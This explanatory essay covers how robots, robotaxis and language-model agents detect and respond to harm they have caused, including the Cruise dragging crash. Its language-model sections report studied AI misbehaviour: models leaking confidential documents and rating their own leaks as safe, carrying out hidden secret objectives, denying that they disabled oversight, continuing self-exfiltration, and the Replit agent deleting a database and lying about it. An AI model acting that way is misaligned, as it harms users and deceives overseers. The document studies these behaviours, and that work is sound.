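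IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, says the 2025 edition sets limits on both force and pressure. Force limits usually matter for contact with large surfaces such as the robot's arm, and pressure limits matter especially for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. The company also distinguishes between two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps a hand or another body part and the person cannot move away. In *transient* contact, the robot only pushes a body part that is free to move.

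The residual cannot show whether the robot has exceeded a pressure limit, because it contains no information about the area of contact. A padded surface and the corner of a metal part can produce the same residual if they press with the same force in the same place. Engineers can measure the pressure directly with special devices, using a standard method described in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures*. The limits don't cover every robot that touches people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the revised standard, excludes military and healthcare robots, service robots that the public can approach, and household products.

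The residual also doesn't show what touched the arm or who caused the contact. In the hand test the person hit the robot, but the robot could have produced a similar signal by hitting him. In another test, Haddadin and colleagues attached a 2.4 kg mass to the arm without telling the software, which calculated a steady outside force of about 23.5 newtons, the weight of the mass. These ambiguities may be acceptable on a factory floor, where an unnecessary stop usually only delays work, but a robot that has to judge whether it harmed someone needs more information.

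### The ethical adaptor

The ethical adaptor compares the damage a robot expected to cause with the damage that followed. Arkin and colleagues tested it only in a simulator. Before a simulated aircraft fires, one part of its software estimates the *collateral damage*, which here means deaths among civilians or friendly troops and damage to civilian buildings. After the shot, the software makes a second estimate from its sensors, reports from human commanders and any other available intelligence. It then checks each type of damage i:

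dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

In this formula, dᵢ is the observed damage, d̂ᵢ is the predicted damage and tᵢ is a tolerance. If the observed damage exceeds the prediction by more than the tolerance, the adaptor adds guilt. Criticism from human operators can also add guilt.

To calculate how much to add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a psychological model that estimates the probability that a person feels guilty in a given situation. Their version is

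guilt = a (β − θ)

Here β is a score for the situation, θ is a guilt threshold that the operators set for each robot before the mission, and a is a scaling factor for the importance of the mission. The score β is a weighted sum of four quantities, plus an adjustment from the operator:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
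| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

In the main example, an unmanned helicopter patrols two zones with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It drops a bomb on an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces then report that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the helicopter's own sensors detect a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor counts two casualties, plus one unit of error for the casualties and one for the building. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75. The example makes no deduction for θ and no operator adjustment:

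0.75 × (0 + 2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

The maximum total is 100, but each class of weapon has its own lower threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. When the total is at 57.75, the adaptor disables the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more noncombatants than it predicted. This raises the total to the maximum, and the adaptor disables all the remaining weapons. The total can only rise during a mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

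Arkin and colleagues say they chose the weights arbitrarily, as "illustrative placeholders only". The example therefore shows that the mechanism runs, but gives no evidence that a real robot would disarm at the right time.

### What the adaptor leaves out

With these weights, the adaptor responds mainly to errors in its predictions. The two deaths add 1.5 to the total after scaling, while the failure to predict them adds 37.5. If the software had correctly predicted two deaths and the target's importance had allowed them, the strike would have added at most 1.5. After 66 such strikes and 132 deaths, the total would still be at most 99. The military might regard those deaths as permissible, but the families of the dead would still say the robot had harmed them.

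Another problem is that the scaling factor makes the adaptor record less harm on important missions. The same deaths and the same damaged building would add 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. If every strike did this much damage, two strikes would disable all the weapons on a mission of low or medium importance, and it would take three on one of high importance. A commander may have a reason to accept more harm on an important mission, but that reason concerns what the robot should do next, and the adaptor uses it to reduce its measure of what the robot has already done. Anyone who later reads the total would need the scaling factor to work out how much damage the robot did.

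The adaptor also does not test for causation. It treats any damage observed after the robot's shot as caused by that shot. If an enemy shell hit the building just after the bomb, the adaptor would add guilt for all the damage. This is even cruder than the but-for test, because the software does not check what would have happened if the robot had not fired. Balkenius and Canamero, who study emotions in robots, argue that a robot should be able to learn about responsibility and causation, and count this among the foundations for robots that could feel guilt.

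Wrongly attributing harm to the robot may be a tolerable error here. Arkin and colleagues designed the adaptor so that uncertain or inaccurate information can only make the robot less destructive. A false attribution takes away weapons the robot could have kept, which could endanger troops who depend on the robot. Missing harm is the more serious error, and the adaptor is vulnerable to it because it depends on outside information. In the example, ground forces discovered the two deaths. Without their report, the adaptor would have counted only the building and added 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 instead of 57.75. A robot operating far from friendly troops might receive no such report.

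### Guilt after the harm

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objects that software of this kind activates only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. He reports that Arkin accepts this but replies that the machine could learn to avoid similar situations. LaGrandeur doubts this would work, because few battlefield situations are identical, and he asks how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to learn from.

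The prototype leaves that question open because it does not learn in this way. Arkin and colleagues' design includes a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions to the robot's rules, but they had not built that part. During a mission, the adaptor only removes weapons. It does not identify why a prediction was wrong, so the helicopter can make the same mistake at its second target with a smaller weapon.

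Arkin and colleagues offer a better defence when they argue that a robot able to "throw down one's arms" after unexpected events is better than one that cannot. This argument holds even if the next situation does not resemble the last. In the example, the adaptor does not prevent the deaths at either target, but it does prevent a third attack. The benefit depends on how much harm the robot does before it reaches the limit, which is unknown because the weights are arbitrary.

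LaGrandeur also criticises reducing guilt to a true-or-false variable. That criticism does not apply to the adaptor, whose guilt value rises by degrees and disables different weapons at different levels.

### Recognising harm in a scene

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend this work to robots that care for children and elderly people, and to add emotions such as compassion and remorse. But a count of deaths and damaged buildings would miss most of the harm a robot could do in a home or a hospital. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) examine what a healthcare robot would need in order to recognise harm, and some of them are developing a technology for this called *moral-scene assessment*.

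Hutler and colleagues start with a *harm ontology*, a systematic catalogue of the ways people can be harmed. The ontology is a graph that connects features of objects to people's vulnerabilities. Computer vision identifies the objects and people in a scene, and the graph links them to possible hazards. In this approach, danger depends on the object, the person and whether the person is exposed to the object. For example, a small object on the floor is more dangerous to a toddler, who may swallow it, than to an adult.

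Two of their examples show why a contact detector is not enough. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe causes a moment's inconvenience, which they do not count as harm. A supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly person's cane may cause a serious injury. Hitting the cane might produce less force than hitting the toe, so a force threshold high enough to exclude the toe could also exclude the cane. The injury happens when the person falls, and by then the robot may no longer be touching anything.

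Whether physical damage counts as harm can also depend on the task. Hutler and colleagues say a surgical robot must recognise that a proper incision is not a harm to avoid, while an accidental nick to an artery is. A detector that treated every cut as harm would halt the surgery at the first incision, possibly leaving the patient worse off.

Designers also have to decide which harms a robot should count as its own in its calculations. Hutler and colleagues call this the robot's *sphere of responsibility*, meaning causal responsibility rather than moral or legal blame. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs cannot be responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive the fall. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the resulting infection, even though its mistake was a failure to act. A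 robot may not be responsible when a competent adult chooses to take a risk. These boundaries depend on the robot's task and abilities, so designers cannot use the same list of harms for every robot.

Some harms leave no physical trace. The proposed ontology includes financial loss, emotional distress, damage to a person's dignity or reputation, and damage to objects of cultural value. Hutler and colleagues cite studies in which elderly patients became as attached to robotic pets as to real animals. A robot could therefore distress people who are attached to it without touching them, and neither a torque sensor nor a damage estimate like the adaptor's would detect that distress.

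The article by Hutler and colleagues is theoretical and reports no tests of the system. Their graph is mainly for identifying hazards before anyone is hurt. In the supermarket, it might connect the robot's path with the cane and the risk of a fall. To recognise the harm afterwards, the robot would also have to notice that the person was on the floor, remember that she had been standing, and connect the fall to its own brief contact with the cane.

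## Whether language-model agents recognise harm they have done

A language-model agent has an advantage over the supermarket robot, because it normally reads a written list of its recent actions before each new step. If the clinic's receptionist could type "the bookings are gone" into the agent's window at 10:30, the agent would read her message alongside its own deletion command from 10:00. To answer "I caused this" for good reasons, it would have to know that the deletion was its own action, judge that it did harm, and say so truthfully.

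An agent can have any of these abilities without the others. It may know that it deleted the folder but consider this harmless, or it may recognise the harm and deny it. Researchers have mostly tested the abilities separately, and often in short conversations rather than long jobs like the one at the clinic.

### Knowing whose action it was

Labels in the text a model reads attribute each part to the user, a tool or the model itself. These labels don't prove who wrote the text, because whoever runs the software can write anything under the model's label. Researchers call this *prefilling* and use it to test whether a model can distinguish its own output from text that someone else wrote under its label.

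In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran such a test on the Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He asked each model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind. He then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether that answer was intended or an accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

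Lindsey then changed the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. He added the pattern that represents "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted word appeared. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word less often. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on what it had been preparing to say, and not only on the words in front of it. But in the examples Lindsey gives, the model falsely claimed that it had intended the planted word, and made up a reason for having thought of it.

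In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might plant a concept in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. The best models noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, with essentially no false alarms. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. He calls the ability "highly unreliable".

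Models also respond differently to their own text without being asked about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models are about the next word as they read different texts. Five models each answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read the answers from all five. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models tested and strongest in the largest. A version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to act as an assistant did not show it.

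A model does not seem to use this reaction when it answers a question about authorship. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone had prefilled the answer. Across five such topics, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%. The researchers then replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one from a prompt that did ask about haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. When they transferred only the part of the representation linked to uncertainty, the model's judgement did not change. A model may therefore process its own text differently from other text and still give a wrong answer about who wrote it. G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose own words alternate with large amounts of text from tools and files.

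In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text that someone else has inserted into their output. They used simple questions of taste, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and asked the model whether anyone had done so. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

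They also tested longer records, including coding jobs in which a model had used tools to fix faults in real software. Each model had to say whether it or something else had produced the earlier steps. The table gives accuracy with the basic version of the question, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Coding jobs | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 50% |
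| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 50% |

These scores depend heavily on how the question is worded. A more detailed question raised Opus 4.6's score on coding jobs from 54% to 86%. When the question did not mention that text might have been inserted, almost every model scored close to chance. Some correct answers also had little to do with a model recognising its own work. Opus 4.5, for example, sometimes relied on stray formatting tags that the testing software had added to other models' messages.

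Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding job as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and answered, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias is especially awkward for harm detection because a detector that had it would tend to disown failures, where most of the harm occurs.

Models can also accept blame for something they did not do. Wang and colleagues planted plainly wrong answers to moral questions, for example that it is unacceptable to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 usually went back to the sensible answer, but it almost never said that the planted text came from elsewhere. In the niece example, it apologised for its first response, which it had not written. An agent that accepts blame this readily could also accept it for a network fault.

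An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by having the software that runs the agent's tool calls log each one, without asking the model. Lindsey's definition of introspection excludes cases where a model learns about itself by reading its own outputs, though he grants that this can be useful in practice. It would be enough for the clinic, provided the record is accurate and the agent reads it.

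### Judging one's own action

A model can judge an action less accurately when it knows the action was its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* tested this by showing ten models the same action in different positions in a conversation. In the neutral version, a user presented code or a proposed action and asked the model to rate it. In the other versions, the action appeared in the model's own output, and the model rated it either in the same response or when the user asked afterwards.

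In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches (changes to a program's code) and rated how likely each was to be correct. The researchers ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. The AUROC is 1 for perfect ratings and 0.5 for random guesses.

| How GPT-5 saw its own patch | AUROC |
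|---|---|
| Presented by a user in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In its previous message | 0.92 |
| In the same message as the rating | 0.89 |

The model ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in the neutral version and about 11 in 100 when it rated its patch immediately. Most of the change came from faulty patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

The bias also affected judgements of danger. In one setting, instructions that the researchers had hidden in the code led models to write insecure patches. A model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral version, and 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less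 common.

Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. Average ratings for different statements of authorship typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Models were lenient when the action appeared in their own part of the conversation, and usually most lenient when they really had produced it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared as its own, so a developer who tests a detector on stored examples from another model could miss the problem completely. Giving models more room to reason before they answered did not consistently help.

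As a simple remedy, the operator can copy the agent's record into a new conversation and have a model judge it there. This takes more computing because the model can't reuse its work from the old conversation. The clinic's agent would then delete folders in one conversation, and a model, possibly the same one, would judge the deletions in another.

In these experiments, the models rated how correct or risky an action looked but were not then shown the damage, so the results measure something narrower than recognition of harm. The clinic's agent at 10:30 would have the receptionist's message, which is much stronger evidence than a folder's name. It might drop its lenient view at once, or it might blame the booking program. The researchers also used simple prompts and say it is unclear how much the bias matters in long jobs.

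### Saying so truthfully

At OpenAI, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a "confession" after finishing a task, a separate report on whether they had done what they were supposed to do. Another model graded the confession, which was rewarded only for honesty. A model could therefore earn a reward for admitting that it had cheated on the main task. In one experiment, a model learned to fool a weak grader about the number of words in each line of its answer. Over time, it admitted the wrong word counts in more of its confessions, until it did so in nearly all of them.

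Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 examples, none of which mentioned secret goals. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, a user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, which they told it to keep confidential. In one task, it had to organise a day trip for a user while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it had to book flights with a single airline even though its flights cost far more. Afterwards the researchers asked the model to choose between two statements, one admitting hidden goals and one denying them.

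The answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1. The original model never admitted a hidden objective and scored 0. The trained model's false alarm rate, for confessing to an objective it did not have, was at most 1%. Under follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The trained model could still admit its objective honestly when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story.

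This is a striking result about honesty, but the model was not detecting harm. It only had to report what was in its instructions. Li and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the instructions contained a hidden objective, whether or not the model had achieved it. Success rates on the hidden objectives ranged from 45% to 100%, so some of the correct admissions concerned plans that had failed. The clinic's agent had no hidden objective, so if asked about one, its honest answer would be no.

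Li and colleagues also asked the model whether it was engaging in behaviour that could cause harm. These questions worked worst of the four kinds they tried. One explanation they offer is that some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. They also suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to apply words like "harmful" to itself. That reluctance would be a serious defect in a harm detector, which has to be able to call its own behaviour harmful.

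The improvement in these experiments may also overstate the gain in honesty. Li and colleagues trained the model both to give false answers and to admit them. When the model is trained only on the admissions, the benefit reportedly almost disappears, because the original model already answered those questions honestly. If so, honesty training works only on examples where the model would otherwise have lied. A developer who wanted truthful reports of harm would first have to find situations in which the model lies about harm.

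OpenAI's models also confessed fairly well before the extra training. When the researchers examined mistaken confessions, they found no deliberate omissions, either before or after training. The errors came from confusion or ambiguity, so the training may mainly have made the models more thorough. It is also unclear whether a separate place for confessions helps. In experiments at Anthropic, reserving a marked section of the output for honest statements worked no better than training the model to be more honest in general.

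The distinction between honesty and thoroughness may matter less for detecting harm than for studying deception. The clinic's agent isn't hiding anything at 10:30. Training that made it go back and check what it had deleted would be useful even if its honesty stayed the same.

Other researchers want agents to report their own misbehavior without being questioned. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026) trains them to give a visible signal when they act deceptively, and finds that they also give it in situations unlike those in training.

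### Stopping without reporting

A truthful report matters most if the agent gives it unprompted, and few models do this reliably. Wang and colleagues tested for this with 500 artificial records of agents doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or opening data without authorisation. They cut each record short and had a model continue as if the earlier actions were its own. Another model judged whether the first model continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

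| Model | Did not continue the misconduct | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 92% | about 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 76% | about 17% |

Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the misconduct most often, about 48% of the time, and most models did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 stopped most often, about 94% of the time. Haiku 4.5 stopped without acknowledging the misconduct in at least 54% of runs, a minimum that assumes all its acknowledgements came from runs in which it stopped.

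If the agent at the clinic stopped without reporting anything, the technician would assume it had finished early and might even restart it.

The figures for stopping may be too high. The models had not written the earlier steps, and when Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about this, it answered correctly for 88% of the records. A model that can tell that the misconduct came from elsewhere, or that it is in a test, may refuse to continue for that reason. An earlier assessment by Anthropic, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun to copy itself to computers outside the company's control, it generally continued. Anthropic said the model deferred too much to a past instance of itself.

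### Recognising harm before acting

A confession comes too late to prevent the first damage. One proposal is to start with confessions and train the model to recognise its mistakes progressively earlier. The model would first learn to report a mistake after finishing its answer, then to correct it before the answer ends, and then to interrupt itself partway through. Later it would learn to hesitate just before the mistake, and finally to avoid it without any visible pause. The training would reward a correction at any point, but would reward earlier corrections somewhat more.

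The idea depends on the claim that a model can recognise a finished mistake more easily than it can prevent one. If a model develops internal signals that distinguish its mistakes from its correct work, those signals might become available while it is still writing. But signals that work on a complete answer might be useless halfway through.

The proposal is untested. Its first experiment would use a database of invented facts, so that researchers can mark exactly where a false claim begins and count how much text follows before the model corrects it. They would also have to check that the model does not interrupt correct answers. A model could appear to improve by learning where mistakes usually occur, so the researchers also plan to look for the signals inside the model at earlier and earlier points.

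This approach suits false claims better than it suits the clinic's accident. A false claim is already wrong when the model writes it, and the facts that contradict it may be in the model's input. The clinic's agent had no such facts at 10:00, so it would also have to learn to look for them, for example by searching the server's settings for the folder's name before deleting anything.

### The Replit deletion

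In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live company database, an accident similar to the clinic's. Li and colleagues cite a news report that the agent lied about the deletion when the user questioned it. They use the case to show why developers cannot simply trust a model's answers.

A false denial alone does not show that the agent lied, because lying requires knowing what it had done. The agent may have failed to connect the deletion with its own command, as models sometimes do with unsuccessful work. It may have known about the command but judged it harmless, or recognised both the act and the harm and still given a false answer. Li and colleagues also cite research in which OpenAI's o1 model usually kept denying malicious actions, such as disabling oversight, when researchers asked follow-up questions.

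Each explanation calls for a different repair. If the agent did not recognise its own command, its software should give it a reliable list of the commands it has sent. If it judged the deletion too leniently, it could judge it again in a new conversation. Honesty training addresses only the case in which the agent knew the truth and denied it. To choose between these repairs, an investigator would have to know whether, when the user asked, the agent's input included the deletion command, the tool's reply, or any sign that the data was gone.

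An admission would have needed the same checks, because models also apologise for text they did not write. The owner could find out most quickly whether the data was gone by looking in the database.

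## When a machine should stop after causing harm

A machine that detects harm can make an injury worse if it responds badly. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. The vehicle had a subsystem for detecting collisions and choosing what to do next.

### The Cruise crash

The empty robotaxi was driving alongside a Nissan with a human driver when a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct what happened next. Cruise (2024) released that analysis as part of a law firm's report. The times run from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

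| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The vehicle stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 s | Uneven wheel speeds trigger a fault response |
| 8.8 s | The vehicle comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

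Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis, and the public version is heavily redacted. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford's law school, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, assumes that the report favours Cruise where the facts are ambiguous, but considers the basic facts accurate enough to learn from.

### Which judgement failed

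Cruise's software chose its response to each collision based on the type of object, the part of the vehicle it hit and the likely severity. The software correctly detected this collision. It was no longer classifying the object in front of the vehicle as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect the response, because the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person.

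The software misjudged the point of impact, which it inferred from the objects it had been tracking just before the collision. At that moment most of the pedestrian was outside the view of the vehicle's laser sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the vehicle's side. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a manoeuvre to pull over in the outermost lane. The vehicle was already in that lane, but it moved anyway because its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

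During the dragging, the pedestrian's body resisted the vehicle's motion, and the left rear wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others. Fault-monitoring software registered this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the vehicle, without detecting the harm. Koopman notes that the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Like the residual in a robot arm, the wheel speeds showed that something was opposing the motion, but not what it was. The pedestrian's legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

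Exponent calls the software's error about the point of impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Koopman also objects to the rule that let the vehicle move at all after hitting something its software treated as a possible person. The vehicle drove off a twentieth of a second after stopping. His explanation is more useful to designers, because sensors and maps will always contain some errors, and a rule against moving would have protected the pedestrian despite both errors.

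### The recall and the case for waiting

A month after the crash, Cruise filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driverless system and estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's vehicles had driven a little over 5 million miles by then. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5% and 39%. The crash is therefore compatible with the estimate, but fits the higher rate better. At the estimated rates, a fleet driving a million miles a week would average one such collision every 10 to 100 weeks.

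The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, which Cruise said would have kept the vehicle stationary on 2 October. The update fixes the response to a pedestrian lying low in front of the vehicle, but moving still may not be safe when the vehicle correctly detects someone at its side.

In May 2025, an e-scooter rider struck a stopped, empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, and fell to the ground directly beside it (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). The robotaxi then started to move. It stopped without touching the rider, who had minor injuries from the original crash, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. The motoring site Carscoops reports that Zoox's software could miss people lying in certain places right next to a stopped or slow vehicle.

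Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that a robotaxi should not move after an injury crash without input from a human driver or a very fast response from a remote operator. The Cruise vehicle sent its remote staff a request for guidance but started to pull over before they answered. The staff connected within 5 seconds, but by then the dragging had already begun.

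A rule like Koopman's would delay traffic many times for each injury it prevented. Suppose that one collision in 1,000 leaves someone under the vehicle and that an operator needs a minute to check. The other 999 checks would block lanes for about 17 hours in total, but for only a minute in each place. That delay seems acceptable to prevent one dragging, provided the operator can tell which collision left someone under the vehicle.

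It is less certain that the operators in Arizona would have stopped the manoeuvre. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the vehicle's hood and hearing the bumps, yet the remote team initially described the accident as a minor collision. An operator who believed that might have approved the pull-over. The value of human confirmation therefore depends on what the operator is asked to confirm. Koopman's stricter condition is that the robotaxi should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user (anyone on the road outside a vehicle) is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under the robotaxi.

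### Full halt

The Cruise vehicle should have stayed still, but a machine that has caused harm can also keep running with fewer powers, undo what it did, move to a safe state, or hand the decision to a person. Each of these is right in some cases and causes more harm in others.

A *full halt* stops everything the machine is doing. This is usually best when continuing could add to the harm and stopping has few drawbacks. It is more dangerous when other people or programs depend on the machine's next action. For example, an abrupt stop can cause a collision. In an investigation of Zoox, NHTSA found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Those vehicles weren't responding to harm they had caused, but a vehicle that braked just as hard after a false alarm from its harm detector would create the same danger.

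A stationary vehicle can also block people who need to get past. Before the Cruise crash, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted emergency scenes. Koopman suggests that these complaints may have led Cruise to program its vehicles to pull over immediately, although the redacted report doesn't give this reason. If he is right, an attempt to keep stopped vehicles out of the way contributed to the worse harm that the vehicle caused by moving.

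In software, the danger often comes from stopping halfway. Suppose the clinic's agent is moving the booking data to a larger disk, copying each file and deleting the original before starting the next. Halfway through, the booking program fails because some of its files have moved. If a harm detector then cuts off the agent's access to its tools, half the data is on each disk and the program can use neither half. Letting the agent finish might restore the bookings within minutes.

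Engineers can avoid much of this problem by arranging the work so that it is safe to halt at any point. The agent could copy all the files first, switch the booking program to the new disk, and delete the originals last, so that a complete copy of the data always exists. Databases offer a similar protection called a *transaction*, which groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do.

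Some functions should also keep working after a halt. After the Cruise crash, emergency responders used the robotaxi's voice link to ask remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian. A halt that switched off all the car's electronics would have cut that link. A halted machine should also still be able to call for help. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors had contacted the emergency services, who came because a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

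### Losing some powers

A machine can often keep working if it loses the ability that caused the harm. The ethical adaptor does this by disabling a robot's weapons one class at a time. Zoox's update after the e-scooter crash similarly prevents the vehicle from moving when someone is close. The clinic's agent could lose its delete tool.

The same restriction would be harmful if the agent had instead copied patients' records into a public folder. Deleting the copy would be the quickest way to limit the damage, but the agent could not do that without its delete tool. Designers therefore have to match the restriction to the harm, which requires a detector that can identify what went wrong.

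Cruise already had a graded scheme, but it graded something else. Its vehicles used five *degraded states*:

| State | Response |
|---|---|
| DS1 | Continue all operations until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | Finish the current trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| DS3 | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Slow down gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as intersections |
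| DS5 | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The scale measures how well the vehicle can still drive, not whether it may have hurt someone. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and the vehicle was not in a degraded state just before it. The scheme therefore placed no limits on the vehicle until the pedestrian's body interfered with its wheels. A version designed to respond to harm would also need to restrict a vehicle that works perfectly but might have someone underneath it.

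### Undoing the act

Reversing an action can be the best response when the machine knows exactly what it changed and nothing else has changed since. If the clinic has a backup from a minute before the deletion and nobody has made a booking since, the agent can restore the folder and the patients lose only a little time.

An hour later, restoring the old folder could do new damage, because the receptionist may have started a fresh list of appointments in the booking program and the restore could overwrite it. It is safer to restore the backup to a different place and let someone compare the two versions. Deleted files also often remain on a disk until new data overwrites them, so an agent that hurries to repair its mistake could overwrite the only recoverable copy.

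Physical actions are harder to undo. The Cruise vehicle came to rest with a rear wheel on the pedestrian's legs, so backing up could have injured her again.

### The minimal risk condition

Cruise designed the pull-over manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, away from moving traffic. The term comes from a standard published by SAE, an engineering association, and Koopman points out that the standard does not claim to cover safety. The name misleadingly suggests that when a vehicle needs to reach this condition, moving towards it always makes people safer.

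Moving to such a state is often right when the vehicle's current position is the main danger. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Parked at the kerb, the cars would obstruct fewer people.

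The Cruise vehicle's situation was different because the pedestrian was under the car, and driving to a supposedly safer place dragged them. Before a machine moves to a safe state, it has to establish that the move itself is safe, and after a collision it may have lost the information it needs to do so. The Cruise vehicle had such information about the pedestrian for most of the previous 38 seconds, but the impact happened where its sensors were weakest.

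### Handing over to a person

Handing the decision to a person makes sense when the machine's information about events is unreliable. In the Cruise crash, an operator could at least have asked why a pedestrian had disappeared from the vehicle's record just before a collision. But this only works if someone is free to answer, and during the Waymo stoppage so many vehicles sent requests at once that answers were delayed.

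Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car asks a person to confirm that it has made the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The power cut caused a surge of these requests and a backlog, and Waymo admits that the delays contributed to congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic by hand.

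Suppose 10 operators answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 40 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and a car that joins it after 10 minutes will wait another 10 minutes for an answer. The waiting cars together block the road, even though each one stopped as a precaution.

The machine therefore needs a default action for when nobody answers. After possible contact with a person, it should stay where it is, because a wrong movement could be far worse than a long wait. At a dark traffic light with no sign of an accident, carefully treating the junction as a four-way stop or pulling over to the kerb may be better than waiting in the road. Waymo has since begun to give its cars more information about regional power cuts.

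### Stopping before the harm

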